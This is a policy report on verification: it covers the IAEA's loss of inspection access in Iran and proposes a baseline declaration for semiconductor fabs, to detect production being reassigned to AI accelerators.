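Inspectors found the Fordow change after losing much of their equipment elsewhere in Iran. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed 27 cameras and other instruments installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, including the enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant. Many of the cameras had covered the manufacture and storage of centrifuges. Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment halls, but Iran had not allowed daily access on request since February 2021.

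According to its report of 31 May 2023, the IAEA replaced some of the cameras that month, installing new ones at workshops in Isfahan that make centrifuge parts. This left an 11-month gap in the recordings.

Inspectors last entered Fordow on 10 June 2025, according to the agency's report of 3 September 2025. The plant was then producing uranium enriched to 5, 20 and 60 per cent. Israel began its attacks on Iranian nuclear sites three days later, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency expects, based on satellite images, that Fordow suffered "very significant damage". By the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

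Inspectors regained some access and then lost it again. The agency and Iran agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran terminated the agreement in November. The IAEA reported on 27 February 2026 that inspectors had still visited nearly every declared facility that the strikes had spared, but had not entered any of the four enrichment plants. They could see activity at Fordow and Natanz in satellite images but could not establish its purpose.

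The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. The agency's June 2026 report records one visit since then, to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and October, but Iran refused access to the other facilities they asked to see, according to the Persian text of the 13 November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

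In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, its first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, though it has not concluded that Iran has done so.

The two sides also disagree about whether inspectors could return. Iranian officials say the bombing blocked all routes to the underground sites, according to Mohammed, in *Grossi* (2026). In September, the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the Board that the IAEA had said no technical obstacle prevented a return to any facility. In a letter of 3 November, Iran instead emphasised American threats of further attacks. The IAEA's director general has proposed gradual steps and suggested revisiting the Cairo procedures.

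### What happens to a baseline when observation stops

Inspectors use visits, seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what they have verified. If a seal on a door is intact, for example, they can rely on last month's count of what is behind it. If the seal was missing for a week, they have to count again, and the new count will not show what happened during that week.

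How much they can rebuild depends on what the record covered.

| Record | Last verified | What inspectors could do on their return |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge production | February 2021 | Count the machines they are shown, without knowing how many Iran made |
| Layout and operation of Fordow | June 2025 | Survey the plant again, and try to separate damage and repairs from other changes |
| Stock of enriched uranium | May to June 2025 | Measure what Iran presents, and investigate anything missing |

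The gap in inspectors' knowledge of centrifuge production is the hardest to repair. The agency warned as early as 2023 that any new baseline would not rule out Iran having made significantly more centrifuges than inspectors had seen. Those machines could be in an undeclared plant, and even a perfect survey of Fordow would not find them.

The uranium is the more urgent concern. The agency estimates that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. That stock contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten SQ. By the November 2026 report, inspectors had been unable to check most or all of it for 17 months, far longer than the one-month detection goal. If they eventually find less than the estimate, they will have to determine whether the rest is under rubble, in another store or in use.

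A layout is easier to record again than a production history, because the building is still there to inspect. But comparing Fordow with its old record will be a poor way to identify suspicious changes, since a bomb, a salvage team or a deliberate reconfiguration could explain a missing pipe.

Iran may also have made changes to the plant that it had declared. On 12 June 2025 it told the agency in writing that it intended to replace the IR-1 centrifuges in six cascades with IR-6 machines, and to start producing uranium enriched to 20 per cent in the other wing. The agency asked for more information the same day. The attacks began the next morning, and inspectors do not know whether Iran carried out any of these plans.

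## What a baseline record of a chip fab would contain

IAEA inspectors could object to the new connections at Fordow because Iran had described the old ones two months earlier. Chipmakers keep detailed records of their own fabs, but no international body holds a copy, and nobody seems to have published a design information questionnaire for a fab. A few proposals include items that one might cover. Baker proposes that states declare the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of the machines that make AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors check that a fab has the manufacturing capacity its owner claims, using cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. Anyone drafting the rest would have to adapt the enrichment form, and a fab's layout makes some items much harder to define than others.

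### Shared tools and the meaning of a "line"

Fab engineers usually group tools by function, with etching tools in some bays and lithography machines in others. Each wafer travels back and forth between the bays, whereas a car on an assembly line passes each station once. *Hybrid ASP-based multi-objective scheduling of semiconductor manufacturing processes (Extended version)* (2023) reports that a typical route has several hundred operations, performed by machines in about one hundred tool groups. A wafer therefore returns to many of the groups repeatedly, which engineers call re-entrant flow. It normally goes through lithography 20 to 30 times, according to *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017). Advanced chips probably need more passes.

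Wafers travel in sealed boxes, which typically hold up to 25 each, on an automated transport system. In most large fabs, its vehicles run on tracks below the ceiling. Between steps, the boxes wait in automated stores called stockers, often at the end of a bay. Software decides which box goes to the next free tool, since wafers for different products and at different stages compete for the same machines. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) notes that routes have a lot in common within one technology and less across technologies. Two chips made on the same node may therefore make nearly all the same stops.

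A "line" in a fab is often a route through shared tools. A vehicle takes each box of wafers wherever the software sends it, and the track looks the same whichever route the box took, so inspectors have no fixed pipes to follow as they would in an enrichment plant.

If a treaty banned accelerators on "line 3" of a fab, its drafters would have to define line 3. They could list the process flows that the whole fab may run, but inspectors could not see these flows in the layout. They could instead require the owner to reserve certain tools for certain products and keep those tools separate, which would give inspectors a physical boundary to check. The owner would then lose much of the benefit of sharing tools among products. For example, a reserved group with only one tool would stop whenever that tool broke down.

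Tool groups can also be hard to tell apart. Many fab machines are cluster tools, in which a robot arm moves wafers between several process chambers. *ReflecSched* (2025) explains that only some of the chambers have the gas chemistry, radio-frequency power or heat settings a given step needs. Two machines of the same model can therefore belong to different groups even if they look identical from the outside.

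### The questionnaire, item by item

The fab questionnaire in this table was constructed for this report from the nuclear forms. Only the machine identifiers and the check on claimed capacity come from published proposals about AI chips. Most of the nuclear counterparts are on ONR's enrichment form, but the item on transport comes from the US form for reprocessing plants, reproduced in OMB.report's *Reprocessing Plants*.

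| Fab item | Nuclear counterpart | What the operator would declare |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plans | Facility layout | The cleanroom, the support floor, storage, exits and any empty clean space |
| Tool list | Important items of equipment | Maker, model, serial number, position and chambers of each tool |
| Tool groups | Process stages | The steps that each tool or chamber is set up to perform |
| Wafer transport | Methods and routes of transfer | Tracks, stockers, and the points where wafers enter and leave |
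| Gas and chemical lines | Feed, product and tails points | Supply and exhaust lines, and the tools they serve |
| Process flows | Flowsheet for normal operation | The ordered steps, with the tool group for each |
| Capacity | Design capacity and maximum power | Maximum wafers a month for each flow, and maximum power |
| Product families | Forecast of feeds and products | The expected share of wafers for each family of chips |

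The cleanroom is the hall with filtered air where the tools stand. Large fabs usually have a support floor underneath it, with vacuum pumps, power supplies and equipment for treating exhaust gases. Many tools need their own pumps, so inspectors could check the plans of the two floors against each other. They would need an explanation for a row of pumps with no declared tool above it.

Gas and chemical lines are a fab's closest equivalent to the header pipes in a cascade hall. If a line carrying an etching gas continued through a wall into a room with no declared tools, inspectors would want to see the room. The lines could therefore help inspectors find hidden machines, but they would not show whether a declared tool was processing permitted or prohibited wafers, because the tool uses the same pipes for both.

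A map of the tracks would show how wafers normally reach each bay and where they leave the building. It would not show every possible route, because a full box of wafers weighs less than ten kilograms and staff can also move it by hand or on a trolley. A cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, by contrast, weighs tonnes and needs a crane.

Process flows would probably cause the most argument, as the declared cascade connections did at Fordow. If an operator declared only "five-nanometre logic", inspectors would have almost nothing to compare with the next wafer. A more useful declaration would state how many times a wafer passes through each tool group. These counts would give some information about the product because, as *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (2026) points out, the number of layers depends on the chip's architecture or function. Declaring them would also reveal more of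 what chipmakers want to keep secret.

The drafters would also need to define terms such as "recipe", because an operator and an inspector could otherwise sign the same form and understand it differently. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning* uses the word for the whole process flow, while *ReflecSched* describes wafer recipes that determine which chambers can do a step.

Product families matter most for line reassignment, but they are the item in the record that inspectors can learn least about from the building. Inspectors can check a floor plan by walking through the fab, but to check that 70 per cent of the wafers carry phone chips, they would have to examine wafers, masks or production records.

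### How tool counts limit output

A count of tools does allow inspectors to check the capacity item. For each tool group $g$, they multiply the number of tools $N_g$ by the hours in a month $H$, the share of time the tools are available $A_g$, and the wafers each tool can process in an hour $r_g$. This gives the number of passes the group can perform. They then divide by $v_g$, the number of times each wafer has to visit the group. The fab can't produce more than its slowest group allows, so the monthly output $W$ is at most

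$$W = \min_g \frac{N_g \, H \, A_g \, r_g}{v_g}$$

The example below covers four groups over a month of 720 hours. A full calculation would have about a hundred rows. The figure of 25 lithography passes is the middle of the published range, and all the other inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Tool group | Tools | Availability | Wafers per hour, per tool | Passes per wafer | Limit, wafers a month |
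|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 10 | 90% | 200 | 25 | 51,840 |
| Etching | 80 | 85% | 30 | 40 | 36,720 |
| Film deposition | 70 | 85% | 40 | 40 | 42,840 |
| Ion implantation | 8 | 80% | 150 | 15 | 46,080 |

Etching has the lowest limit, so this fab can make at most 36,720 wafers a month. An inspector who counted only the lithography machines, which are the most conspicuous and the hardest to buy, would overestimate the limit by 41 per cent. Adding an eleventh lithography machine would not increase output, but adding twenty etching tools would increase it by about 17 per cent, after which deposition would become the bottleneck.

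The result also depends on the product. If a chip needed 50 etching passes instead of 40, the same etching tools could handle only 29,376 wafers a month. For a fab that makes several products, the passes have to be added up. With $W_p$ wafers of product $p$, each needing $v_{gp}$ passes through group $g$, every group has to satisfy

$$\sum_p v_{gp} W_p \le N_g H A_g r_g$$

The etching group in the example can perform 1,468,800 passes a month. If 20,000 wafers that need 40 passes each use 800,000 of them, the rest are enough for 13,376 wafers that need 50 each. An operator could therefore hide spare capacity by overstating how many passes the declared products need.

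The hourly rates are also uncertain. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) shows that the time a cluster tool takes to process the same type of wafer lot can vary with the other lots it is handling. Its load locks, the small chambers through which wafers enter the vacuum, can limit the tool even when the process chambers have spare capacity. Inspectors would have to measure the rate over a long period or rely on the maker's figures.

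Small errors matter because the prohibited product takes up so little of the fab's capacity. If the etching tools were actually available 86 per cent of the time instead of 85, the limit would rise by 432 wafers a month. At about sixty H100-sized dies per wafer, that is enough for about 26,000 accelerator dies, including defective ones. The capacity formula can expose a fab that makes far more than it declares, but it is not precise enough to detect a few hundred extra wafers, and reassigning a line to the prohibited product might not raise total output at all.

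Inspectors could also count the wafers in process. The American enrichment form (NRC 2020) requires operators to do the same for material inside the plant. In a steady state, the number of wafers in process equals the monthly output multiplied by the months each wafer spends in the fab. If wafers took three months, the example fab would hold about 110,000 of them at full output, in about 4,400 boxes. According to the 2017 lithography paper, fabs size their stockers to hold all the work in process, so storage space also roughly indicates capacity. A fab that declared 20,000 wafers a month but had 110,000 in process would be either producing more than it declared or processing wafers very slowly.

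### What inspectors could check, and how often fabs change

Many fab tools are metres long, so a laser scan should detect an extra one far more easily than a new pipe in a cascade hall. Even the backpack scanner from Onkalo would probably be accurate enough. Inspectors could also scan the tracks, the walls and the larger pipes on the support floor. They would have to read the tools' serial numbers separately, because a scan can't distinguish a tool from a replacement of the same model. No one seems to have published an account of scanning a working fab for this purpose. Tools often stand close together, so they would hide parts of one another from the scanner, and the inspectors' equipment would have to meet the cleanroom's limits on dust.

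Inspectors could use the scans and serial numbers together to verify the floor plans, the tool list and the visible parts of the transport and supply systems. This evidence could also support the declared capacity if inspectors trusted the rates. It could not show how the operator had set up the chambers, which process flows the fab was running or which products it was making.

Inspectors would also find many innocent changes. Chipmakers told the US government in 2023 that fabs "must regularly make equipment and efficiency upgrades" to stay competitive, and that some existing plants were still waiting for new or replacement equipment. There seems to be no published figure for how often a typical fab adds, moves or replaces tools.

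American export licensing offers indirect evidence of how often a fab changes. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, ended three exemptions for foreign-owned fabs in China, it expected more than 1,000 extra licence applications a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. That is about 330 for each exemption, or nearly one a day. But the exemptions covered software and technical information as well as goods, so many of the applications would not have involved a new tool. A single application might also have covered several tools. The figure suggests that these fabs receive controlled items often, but it doesn't show how much their layout changes.

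Suppose, for illustration, that a fab has 1,000 tools and that the operator adds, removes or moves 5 per cent of them each year. Inspectors who scanned the fab monthly would find about four changes per visit. If the operator had reported 98 per cent of the changes correctly, inspectors would have to investigate only one a year, which is manageable. If 20 per cent of the tools changed each year, inspectors would find about 17 changes per visit and, at the same reporting accuracy, have to investigate four a year.

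Upgrades inside existing tools are harder to deal with. A technician might replace a chamber, a power supply or the control software without changing the outside of the machine. If each of the 1,000 tools had one such upgrade every two years, there would be 500 a year, and a scan would probably miss most of them. Some would raise the hourly rate, so the capacity calculation would gradually go out of date even though the tool count stayed the same. The questionnaire would need a rule on which upgrades the operator has to report in advance, like the lists of modifications in American enrichment plants' licences. The rule would have to be broad enough to cover important changes but narrow enough that inspectors don't receive too many notices about minor parts such as pumps.

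### The CHIPS Act guardrails

Some fabs already have a recorded baseline for legal purposes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chipmaking in the United States, and companies that accept the money also accept limits, known as guardrails, on expanding in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the details.

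Each recipient's agreement records the capacity of its existing plants in those countries. For ten years after the award, an increase of more than 5 per cent counts as a "material expansion" if it results from adding a cleanroom, a production line or other physical space. Existing plants that make older types of chip may grow by up to 10 per cent. NIST amended the definition in December 2023 to clarify that building a new fab also counts. A recipient must notify the department of significant transactions that would involve a material expansion, even if it believes an exception applies. It can lose its entire award for a violation.

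The first version of the rule ran into the same problem with innocent changes, because it counted added equipment as well as added space. Chipmakers objected that ordinary upgrades would put them in breach, and NIST dropped the reference to equipment. It explained that cleanroom space, unlike the number of wafers started each month, does not ordinarily fluctuate or change with routine upgrades, and is "substantially easier to monitor". Measuring cleanroom space makes sense for a rule about the size of a fab, but it would not help inspectors detect line reassignment.

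Chipmakers also pointed out that most plants do not always run at their full designed capacity, and that output varies from quarter to quarter. NIST left each plant's baseline to the individual agreement. A fab questionnaire would need to cover both the designed maximum and the current output, because the operator could use the spare capacity for something else.

The guardrails rely heavily on the companies' own notices. NIST estimated that a notice would take two hours to prepare, compared with 360 hours for the American enrichment questionnaire, and assumed at most ten notices a year. It thought an expansion was unlikely to go unnoticed because it requires expensive equipment and several years of work, and the trade press follows such investments closely. This is plausible for a new building, but much less so for a new product made in an existing building.

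According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in October 2025, these limits apply to every recipient with a CHIPS agreement, and a fab's capacity is its number of wafer starts per year. The ten-year periods should therefore still be running in late 2026, unless the government has since changed the terms.

### American licences for fabs in China

The United States also controls which tools can go into certain fabs in China. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC own fabs there that depend partly on American equipment. For several years they could import most of it under an exemption called validated end-user status. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end the exemption. It intended to grant licences for operating existing fabs, but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology.

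The exemptions ended on 31 December 2025. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported that the two Korean companies had received annual licences for 2026. TSMC received one for its Nanjing fab, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. The licences have quantity limits, so the US government must estimate each year how much equipment an existing fab needs just to keep running.

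BIS issues such a licence to the fab itself. The fab then passes the licence number and conditions to its suppliers, who enter the number and a special code in their export filings, as *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026) explains. Inspectors could in principle use the filings to check part of a fab's tool list independently. The filings would not cover Chinese-made tools or show what a tool does after it arrives.

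By late 2026, SK Hynix and the Commerce Department were arguing over what counts as expansion. The company wanted American tools for an empty part of the cleanroom at its Dalian plant, which makes NAND flash memory for data storage. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reports that the company argues it would be equipping existing space, while Washington regards the plan as a possible expansion or upgrade. In early November the department had neither approved nor formally refused the request, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The two sides were separately negotiating the 2027 licence for equipment to maintain the plant. No decision on the dispute seems to have become public by 2 December, when Lee (2026) discussed it in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*.

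The company has a reasonable argument if the baseline is floor space, and the department has one if it is installed tools. Under the CHIPS guardrails, filling an empty cleanroom might not count as a material expansion unless the new tools amounted to an added production line. The Diplomat (2025) notes that Samsung and SK Hynix already faced strict, decade-long limits on expanding their Chinese plants. The guardrails are presumably the reason. Installing tools in an empty cleanroom could therefore comply with one American rule and violate the policy behind another.

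A fab questionnaire could avoid this dispute by recording the empty space, how many tools it could hold, and whether the owner may install them.

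## Which changes of product leave a fab's layout unchanged

A tool list and a measured floor plan would record the parts of a fab that are slow and expensive to change. Some changes of product don't affect any of these parts, but others require moving machines in and out for a year or more, which inspectors could hardly miss.

### One lot's path through the fab

Wafers travel in lots, and a lot is usually the contents of one box. Staff register each new lot in the manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that tracks every lot and directs its processing. The entry names the product, and the MES assigns the route for that product. Most operations then go as follows:

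1. The MES looks up the next operation and the tools that engineers have approved for it.
2. Scheduling software picks one of these tools, and a vehicle brings the box.
3. The tool reads the label on the box, and the MES tells it which recipe to load.
4. The tool processes the wafers and reports the results, and the MES moves the lot on to the next operation.

For lithography, the MES also specifies a mask, which arrives from a separate store in a protective case. The lithography machine loads the mask, lines it up with the layers already on the wafer, and prints the pattern repeatedly until it covers the wafer.

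If a fab's next lot is for an AI accelerator instead of a phone processor on the same node, the tools, gases, pipes, tracks and most of the recipes stay the same. The mask for each lithography pass changes, and so do the exposure settings. Engineers may also adjust some etching and polishing recipes, because the density of a pattern affects how fast material comes off. If the accelerator has more layers of wiring, its route includes more passes.

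A mask is a quartz plate about 15 centimetres square and 6 millimetres thick that weighs roughly 320 grams. A set for 25 lithography passes, with one mask for each, weighs about eight kilograms without the cases. An advanced chip needs more masks, but the set would still fit on a trolley.

The MES has the most complete record of such a switch, but an operator who wanted to deceive inspectors could falsify it. The product name is only a label, so staff could register accelerator lots under a phone chip's name and assign that name a route that uses the accelerator's masks. The tools would still make working accelerators, but the production report would list phone chips.

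### Phone processors and AI chips from the same fabs

Huawei's chips are the clearest example of shared production. The company designs both Ascend AI chips and the Kirin processors in its phones, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei, China's only hope for homegrown AI hardware, prioritizes Ascend AI processors*, SMIC made the Ascend 910B and the Kirin 9000S in the same fab, using the same second-generation 7 nm-class process.

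In *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*, Potkin and Zhu (2024) reported for Reuters that Huawei had prioritized its AI chips and slowed production of its Mate 60 phones. According to iTnews Asia's version of the story, published under the same title, their unnamed sources did not disclose when this began. Huawei had commercial reasons for the change, but under an agreement that restricted AI chips, it would have been a line reassignment. Outsiders learned of it from insiders after it had begun.

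The Huawei case also shows that AI chips do not always need the newest node. Even if a baseline revealed every upgrade to a newer node, a fab could still make AI chips on the node it already had.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is a second example. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the fab uses a four-nanometre process and that Apple reportedly began using it in late 2024 to make the A16 Bionic, an iPhone processor. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive visited to sign the first wafer made there for Blackwell, the company's AI accelerator, as NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* also describes. Peddie, in *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out*, says the process is 4NP, a variant of the four-nanometre node. The phone chip may use another variant, so there is good evidence that the two products share a building and a node family, but not that they share an identical process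 flow.

Newer nodes also serve both markets. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists smartphones, AI and other high-performance computing, cars and connected devices as uses of its three-nanometre technology. It also mentions HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of HBM stacks. An agreement that covered HBM as well as processors would therefore restrict two products that could be made on the same tools as phone chips.

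A contract manufacturer can shift capacity between customers by changing how many lots of each product it starts. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports that high-performance computing accounted for 66 per cent of revenue, up from 61 per cent a quarter earlier, while smartphones fell from 26 to 22 per cent. These figures are consistent with such a shift but do not measure it, because they are shares of revenue, not wafers, and high-performance computing includes ordinary processors for computers and servers.

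TSMC also shifts work between nodes. Its chief executive told investors in July 2025 that its seven-, five- and three-nanometre nodes and the upcoming two-nanometre node had about 85 to 90 per cent of their tools in common (transcript, TSMC 2025). The company was using seven-nanometre capacity to support five-nanometre production, where capacity was short. Presumably, tools in the older fabs were doing some of the steps for the newer node. If so, inspectors could verify a building as a seven-nanometre fab and later find five-nanometre wafers in it, even though no new machine had arrived.

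### Five classes of change

The table sorts changes of product by what the operator has to alter. The times are rough and assume the operator already has a finished chip design.

| Change of product | What the operator alters | Time to first output | Would a layout baseline show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another design on the same node | Masks, exposure settings and a few recipes | About four months at three nanometres, plus some weeks if the masks don't exist yet | No |
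| A variant of the same node | Masks, more of the recipes, and sometimes a few steps or chambers | Similar if the fab already runs the variant, otherwise longer | Usually not |
| A newer node | Perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the tools, and many recipes | Months to more than a year | Yes, if it lists individual tools |
| Logic to memory, or the reverse | Most or all of the tools | One to two years | Yes |
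| Added HBM or advanced packaging | Tools and floor space in packaging plants, and extra steps for memory wafers | Months in an existing plant, years in a new one | Yes at the packaging plant, but not at a fab that only makes processor dies |

SMIC's phone chips illustrate the first two rows. Fortune's *Huawei new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* (2024) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Mate 70 Pro and found that its processor used the same SMIC process as before, but had a changed circuit layout and a die 15 per cent larger. A year later, the firm examined the next processor, the Kirin 9030, and concluded that SMIC had made it with an "evolved version" of its technology, in the words of Bloomberg's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). Both findings came from a finished chip in a phone already on sale.

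A variant can be very close to its parent. TSMC plans a process called A13 that prints the circuits of its A14 node at 97 per cent of their size. Since $0.97^2 \approx 0.94$, this reduces a chip's area by about 6 per cent, which matches the reduction TSMC states. The design rules are compatible with A14, so customers can reuse much of their existing design work. An inspector with a laser scanner could not detect a 3 per cent change in features far too small to see.

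### Conversions that move machines

#### To a newer node

TSMC has been converting five-nanometre tools to three-nanometre production for well over a year. In July 2025 an analyst told the company that the work seemed mostly done, but TSMC was still converting tools at its Tainan site in April 2026 and said in July 2026 that the work was continuing.

If the two nodes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, a fab with 1,000 tools has to replace or add about 100 to 150. Spread over a year, that is 8 to 13 changes for each monthly inspection, on top of the four or so that inspectors might find from ordinary turnover of 5 per cent a year. Inspectors should notice the difference, particularly if the new tools fall into a few groups.

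The company's figure comes from a remark by its chief executive, who did not explain how he counted. If it applies only to neighbouring nodes, the share of common tools after two steps could fall to between 72 and 81 per cent ($0.85^2$ and $0.9^2$), and the conversion would be even easier to see. The chief executive also said that converting capacity was "not free", though much easier for TSMC because its fabs are in large clusters.

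Samsung reportedly planned a similar change at its Hwaseong site in South Korea. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Pyeongtaek* reported, citing industry sources, that the company had begun installing equipment on a line called S3 to make 7,000 two-nanometre wafers a month by early 2025, and that it planned to convert the remaining three-nanometre lines there by the end of that year. The source is weak, but the plan involved new equipment, as one would expect.

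Samsung is converting its plant in Xi'an, China, from NAND flash memory with about 200 layers of cells to a version with 286. It aimed for 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a year later, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites South Korean media and gives different figures for Samsung's second Xi'an plant, a rise from roughly 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year. It adds that Samsung will convert older lines and install more electroplating equipment in existing workshops.

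Samsung says it is neither expanding capacity nor building new facilities at Xi'an. A baseline that recorded only cleanroom space, as the American CHIPS guardrails largely do, could therefore show no change while the plant switched to a more advanced product. A list of individual tools would show the added electroplating machines.

Conversions also disturb production. The Korea Herald's *Why Korean memory giants aren't rushing to expand DRAM supply* explains that converting a line to a newer chip design takes months of reconfiguring equipment and waiting for yields (the share of chips that work) to stabilise, and that output can fall before it rises. Inspectors who followed monthly output could compare such a dip with changes in the tool list.

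#### Between logic and memory

The best-documented recent case of a fab changing to a very different product is in Tongluo, Taiwan. Bloomberg's *Micron to Buy Taiwan Chip Fabrication Site for $1.8 Billion* (2026) reports that the American memory maker Micron signed a letter of intent in January 2026 to buy a fab there from Powerchip, which makes chips to order. Micron wants to use the fab to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and the kind of memory in HBM stacks.

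The price covered the land, buildings and cleanroom but no production equipment, according to Evertiq's *Micron's PSMC acquisition could support DRAM supply from 2027* (2026). Manufacturing Dive reported that Powerchip would move its operations out over time while Micron equipped the site in phases. Micron planned to refit the cleanroom, which measures about 300,000 square feet (28,000 square metres), according to Pulse 2.0's *Micron Technology To Expand DRAM Capacity With Second Fab Plan*.

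Micron expected to take over the Tongluo fab in the second quarter of 2026 and to produce meaningful numbers of wafers in the second half of 2027, 12 to 21 months later. Under the terms of the deal, it would reuse none of Powerchip's tools, partly because Powerchip wanted to keep using them. A company converting its own fab from logic to memory could keep some of the machines. Even so, an inspector who visited Tongluo before and after the conversion could see the change with little need for a laser scanner.

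Changes between types of memory can be less drastic. Samsung planned to stop making an old form of NAND on Line 12 at Hwaseong as early as March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026). The line had been making roughly 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that Samsung would turn the line into an "end fab" that adds the metal wiring and final layers to DRAM wafers.

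An end fab complicates a baseline because it finishes wafers that were begun in another building. Inspectors with access only to the end fab would see just part of the process flow. If a company split production of an accelerator across several fabs in this way, each fab's layout could match its declaration.

Samsung also has lines that make both NAND and DRAM. DIGITIMES reported that in late 2025 Samsung was considering cutting the NAND share at its Pyeongtaek P1 fab and across Hwaseong. On such a line, the operator might be able to change the proportions within some range by starting more lots of one product, with few changes to the tools.

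#### HBM and packaging

To make the vertical connections in HBM, a manufacturer etches holes through the silicon of the DRAM chips and fills them with metal. It then thins the wafers, stacks the chips and tests the result. Much of this work differs from ordinary memory packaging and needs different machines.

Samsung lacks room to expand at its packaging plants in Cheonan and Onyang, so it is reassigning space and equipment there to advanced packaging, including HBM, according to a source quoted in TechRadar's *Samsung could follow Micron by outsourcing DDR5 and SSD production* (2026). One of its contractors, SFA Semicon, is moving equipment for testing and assembling ordinary memory from Onyang to the Philippines. The first phase was due to begin in November 2026 and the second in spring 2027. A new HBM plant at Onyang will take several years to build.

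Memory makers can also switch from HBM back to conventional DRAM. By August 2026, prices for older types of memory had risen more steeply than HBM prices, and chipmakers had shifted some lines in South Korea back towards conventional DRAM, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. The two products share most of their wafer processing, so this change would probably be much less visible against a baseline of the DRAM fab than against a baseline of the packaging plant.

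None of this equipment needs to be in the fab that makes the processor. Blackwell wafers made in Arizona, for example, still have to go to Taiwan to be finished (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*).

### How much warning a fab's constraints give

A fab needs time to deliver a new product, even if its layout stays the same. This delay gives inspectors useful warning only if they can observe some sign of the change during it.

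| Constraint | Typical delay | Where inspectors would have to look | When the operator avoids the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | One to two years | Design offices and computers | The design already exists |
| Mask making | Weeks | The mask shop | The masks already exist |
| Process qualification | Six to eight months in a new fab | Trial wafers and test results | The fab already runs the process |
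| Yield learning | Months on a new process | Wafer starts compared with good chips | The process is mature |
| Production cycle | About four months at three nanometres | Wafers in process | Never, although priority lots move faster |

The head of TSMC said that its customers take one to two years to design a new chip. Fab inspectors would see none of this work. A state that had made accelerators before the agreement would already have finished designs.

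The fab would probably also have masks for the prohibited chips. An agreement could require fabs to hand over or destroy these masks, but each pattern would survive as a computer file. The operator could use the files to write a new set, so the rule would delay it only by the weeks this takes. Inspectors would see the new masks being made only if they had access to the mask shop. TSMC includes mask making in its capital budget, so the shop may belong to the same company as the fab.

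Qualification means showing that a set of tools makes chips that work reliably. TSMC's Arizona fab began making trial wafers with its four-nanometre process in April 2024, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024), and started volume production in the fourth quarter. TSMC already knew the process from Taiwan, so it needed these six to eight months mostly because the building and tools were new. A fab that has run a process for years can skip most of this qualification when it takes on another design.

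A careful customer would still want to test sample chips before ordering large numbers. With a four-month cycle, the samples take four months and the first production wafers another four. A government in a hurry could start mass production without waiting for the samples and accept the risk that a design mistake would ruin every wafer.

Yield matters more for accelerators than for phone chips because the dies are much larger. If defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, the share of dies of area $A$ that have no defect is

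$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 per cent of accelerator dies of 8 square centimetres are free of defects, compared with 90 per cent of phone dies of 1 square centimetre. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the shares fall to 9 and 74 per cent. At sixty dies per wafer, an operator would need about 370 wafers to make 10,000 good accelerator dies at the lower defect density and about 1,840 at the higher. Yields of real accelerators are higher because designers include spare circuits and makers can switch off faulty ones.

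A fab could therefore make phone chips acceptably but struggle with accelerators. But random defects come mainly from the tools and the process, so a mature line keeps its low defect rate when staff change the masks. Yield learning delays a conversion to a newer node much more than it delays a new design on an old one. Low yield also need not stop an operator willing to waste wafers. Two of Potkin and Zhu's sources said that low yield was holding back the output of Huawei's chips, yet Huawei still gave its accelerators priority.

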